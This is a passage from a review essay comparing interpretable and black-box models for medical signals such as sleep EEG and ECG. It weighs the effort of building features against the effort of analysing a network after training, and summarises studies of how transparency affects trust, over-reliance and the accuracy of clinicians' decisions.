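Van Der Donckt and colleagues took all their features from existing software, and their linear model trained in under a minute on an old processor. They offer this as a counterexample to the complaint that features take a lot of work. However, sleep researchers had already spent decades working out which frequency bands matter, and somebody would have to do similar work first for a new kind of signal.

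Rudin concedes that building interpretable models takes expertise and often requires solving hard optimisation problems. One of her collaborators spent months trying to build a medical scoring system by hand. She argues that in high-stakes decisions the analysts' time still costs less than a flawed model. Prototypes also require expert time. Barnett and colleagues considered only recordings with at least 20 expert votes as prototypes, and the 10,641 candidates received more than 200,000 votes in total.

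When a readable model's assumptions are wrong, it also makes errors that more data won't remove. Suppose a disease moves a brain rhythm from 9 Hz to 11 Hz without changing its strength. A model that receives only the total power between 8 and 12 Hz gets the same number for patients and healthy people, so it can't distinguish the two groups. An unconstrained network could learn the difference. Among Shlezinger's unrolled networks, the design that could correct a faulty description of the problem also performed best when that description was wrong.

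Training a network without design constraints shifts the work to the analysis afterwards. Suppose an engineer patches each of the speech recogniser's 1,000 components for 500 pairs of recordings. At a tenth of a second per run, this takes about 14 hours. But the components can have up to 499,500 connections between them, and testing each connection the same way would take about 290 days. Attribution patching would be far faster but less reliable.

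The time people spend inspecting features may be the larger burden. The sparse autoencoders that Aparin and colleagues trained on Whisper have 73,728 features. Someone who spent one minute listening to examples of each would need about 30 working weeks. Automatic captions shorten this work, but an engineer who changes networks has to repeat most of it.

*From signal to bedside* (Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman, 2026) describes a study in which Arends and colleagues used 12 methods to compute more than 1.5 million attribution maps for ECG networks. The study found that the methods had limited reliability.

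### Seeing the workings and catching the mistakes

These drawbacks are worth accepting if people do something better with a transparent model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 3,800 people recruited online, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw its weights, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight features, but the predictions were the same in nearly every case, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

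People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict, which is the first of the four abilities an engineer wants from a transparent system. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box. On ordinary apartments, people in every group would have done better on average if they had copied the model's prediction instead of adjusting it.

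The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. Participants who could see the weights could have worked out why, but they corrected the prediction less than those who saw a black box. The result held in a second experiment with lower prices.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights were distracting people from the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment, they added a note that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage essentially disappeared. In the third, people made their own estimate before seeing the model, and those with a clear model corrected its mistakes better than before. How and when people see the workings therefore matters. The participants were not experts, and a sleep technician may be harder to distract from an odd recording.

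### Trust, agreement and correct decisions

Trust is how much confidence people say they have in a model, and agreement is how often their answers match the model's. In the first apartment experiment, people reported slightly more confidence in the clear two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, but their estimates were equally close to both models' predictions.

More agreement with a model doesn't always mean more correct decisions either. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. A doctor follows it on 70 of those and on 10 of the 20 it gets wrong. The doctor agrees with the model 80 times and is also right 80 times, because rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one. If an explanation makes the model more persuasive, the doctor might follow it on 76 of the correct answers and 18 of the wrong ones. Agreement would rise to 94, but correct decisions would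 fall to 78.

*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) reports a study of 28 health professionals who received AI advice on breast cancer. When the system displayed a high confidence level for its advice, the professionals trusted it more, relied on it too much and made less accurate diagnoses. Few studies could detect this pattern. The review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found only five that measured clinicians' attitudes, agreement with the advice and performance together.

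### Clinicians reading signals

Barnett and colleagues asked eight medical workers, none of them EEG experts, to classify 100 recordings with and without help from their prototype network. Average accuracy was 47% without help and 71% with it. When helped, the workers saw the network's predicted probabilities along with a similar prototype. No group saw the probabilities alone, so a black box might have helped just as much.

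*A Clinical Decision Support System for Sleep Staging Tasks* separates the effect of explanations from the effect of predictions. Sleep technicians who got predictions with explanations scored 68.0 on macro F1 (here out of 100), against 43.2 without any help. In a separate comparison, technicians scored 60.2 with predictions alone and 61.3 with explanations added, a difference that was not statistically significant. Explanations raised the scores of technicians with less than five years' experience by nearly four points, which was borderline significant. So the predictions probably provided most of the benefit, and the explanations some extra help for less experienced technicians.

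A study of brain surgeons had a similar result, although they were reading images. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that they were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with AI predictions, and 88.5% accurate with both predictions and saliency maps. When the maps led surgeons to change their decisions, 31% of the changes were wrong.

Kraft and colleagues report a much larger benefit. Eight professional scorers marked arousals in sleep recordings with a deep network's help, either from the start or as a check on their own finished work. A transparent version also showed them the network's confidence, its decision threshold and attribution maps. When they used the network as a check, their median performance was about 30% better with the transparent version than with the black box.

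But each condition used a different recording, and the network did better on the one used for transparent checking. Its F2 score, an accuracy measure that penalises missed arousals most, was 0.85 there and 0.79 on the recording for black-box checking, so the scorers' better results may partly reflect better advice from the network. The 30% also measures agreement with the clinical labels used to train the network, so scorers who simply followed the network would tend to score higher. Without help, the scorers barely agreed with one another, with an alpha of 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

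Seven of the eight said they would adopt the system with few or no changes. Most preferred help from the start, which was faster, even though checking afterwards gave more accurate arousal counts. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, 23 British clinicians said they valued explanations from ECG software but could do without them if the system was accurate, which is close to London's position.

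Explanations can improve decisions, though. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, describes a study that gave clinicians both correct and incorrect recommendations. With explanations, they were better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones. More trials should test both kinds of recommendation to distinguish justified agreement from mere persuasion.

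### Engineers as users

All these trials tested people who use a finished system on one case at a time. Engineers have longer to study a system, and they can change it. Rudin describes a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, in which the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped her team correct the data and discover false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly. This is one researcher's account of one project rather than a trial, but experiments with apartment prices can't measure this kind of benefit.

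When the attributions from Kraft's network are added up over many arousals, abdominal breathing, pulse and chest breathing rank highest, although the scoring guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the EEG. The network may have learned that arousals often accompany disturbed breathing, in which case it could miss those that don't. Or the ranking may be misleading, because the attribution method compared every channel with random noise, which Kraft and colleagues admit could distort the results for some channels. An engineer could test the first explanation by counting how many arousals the network misses when breathing stays regular.
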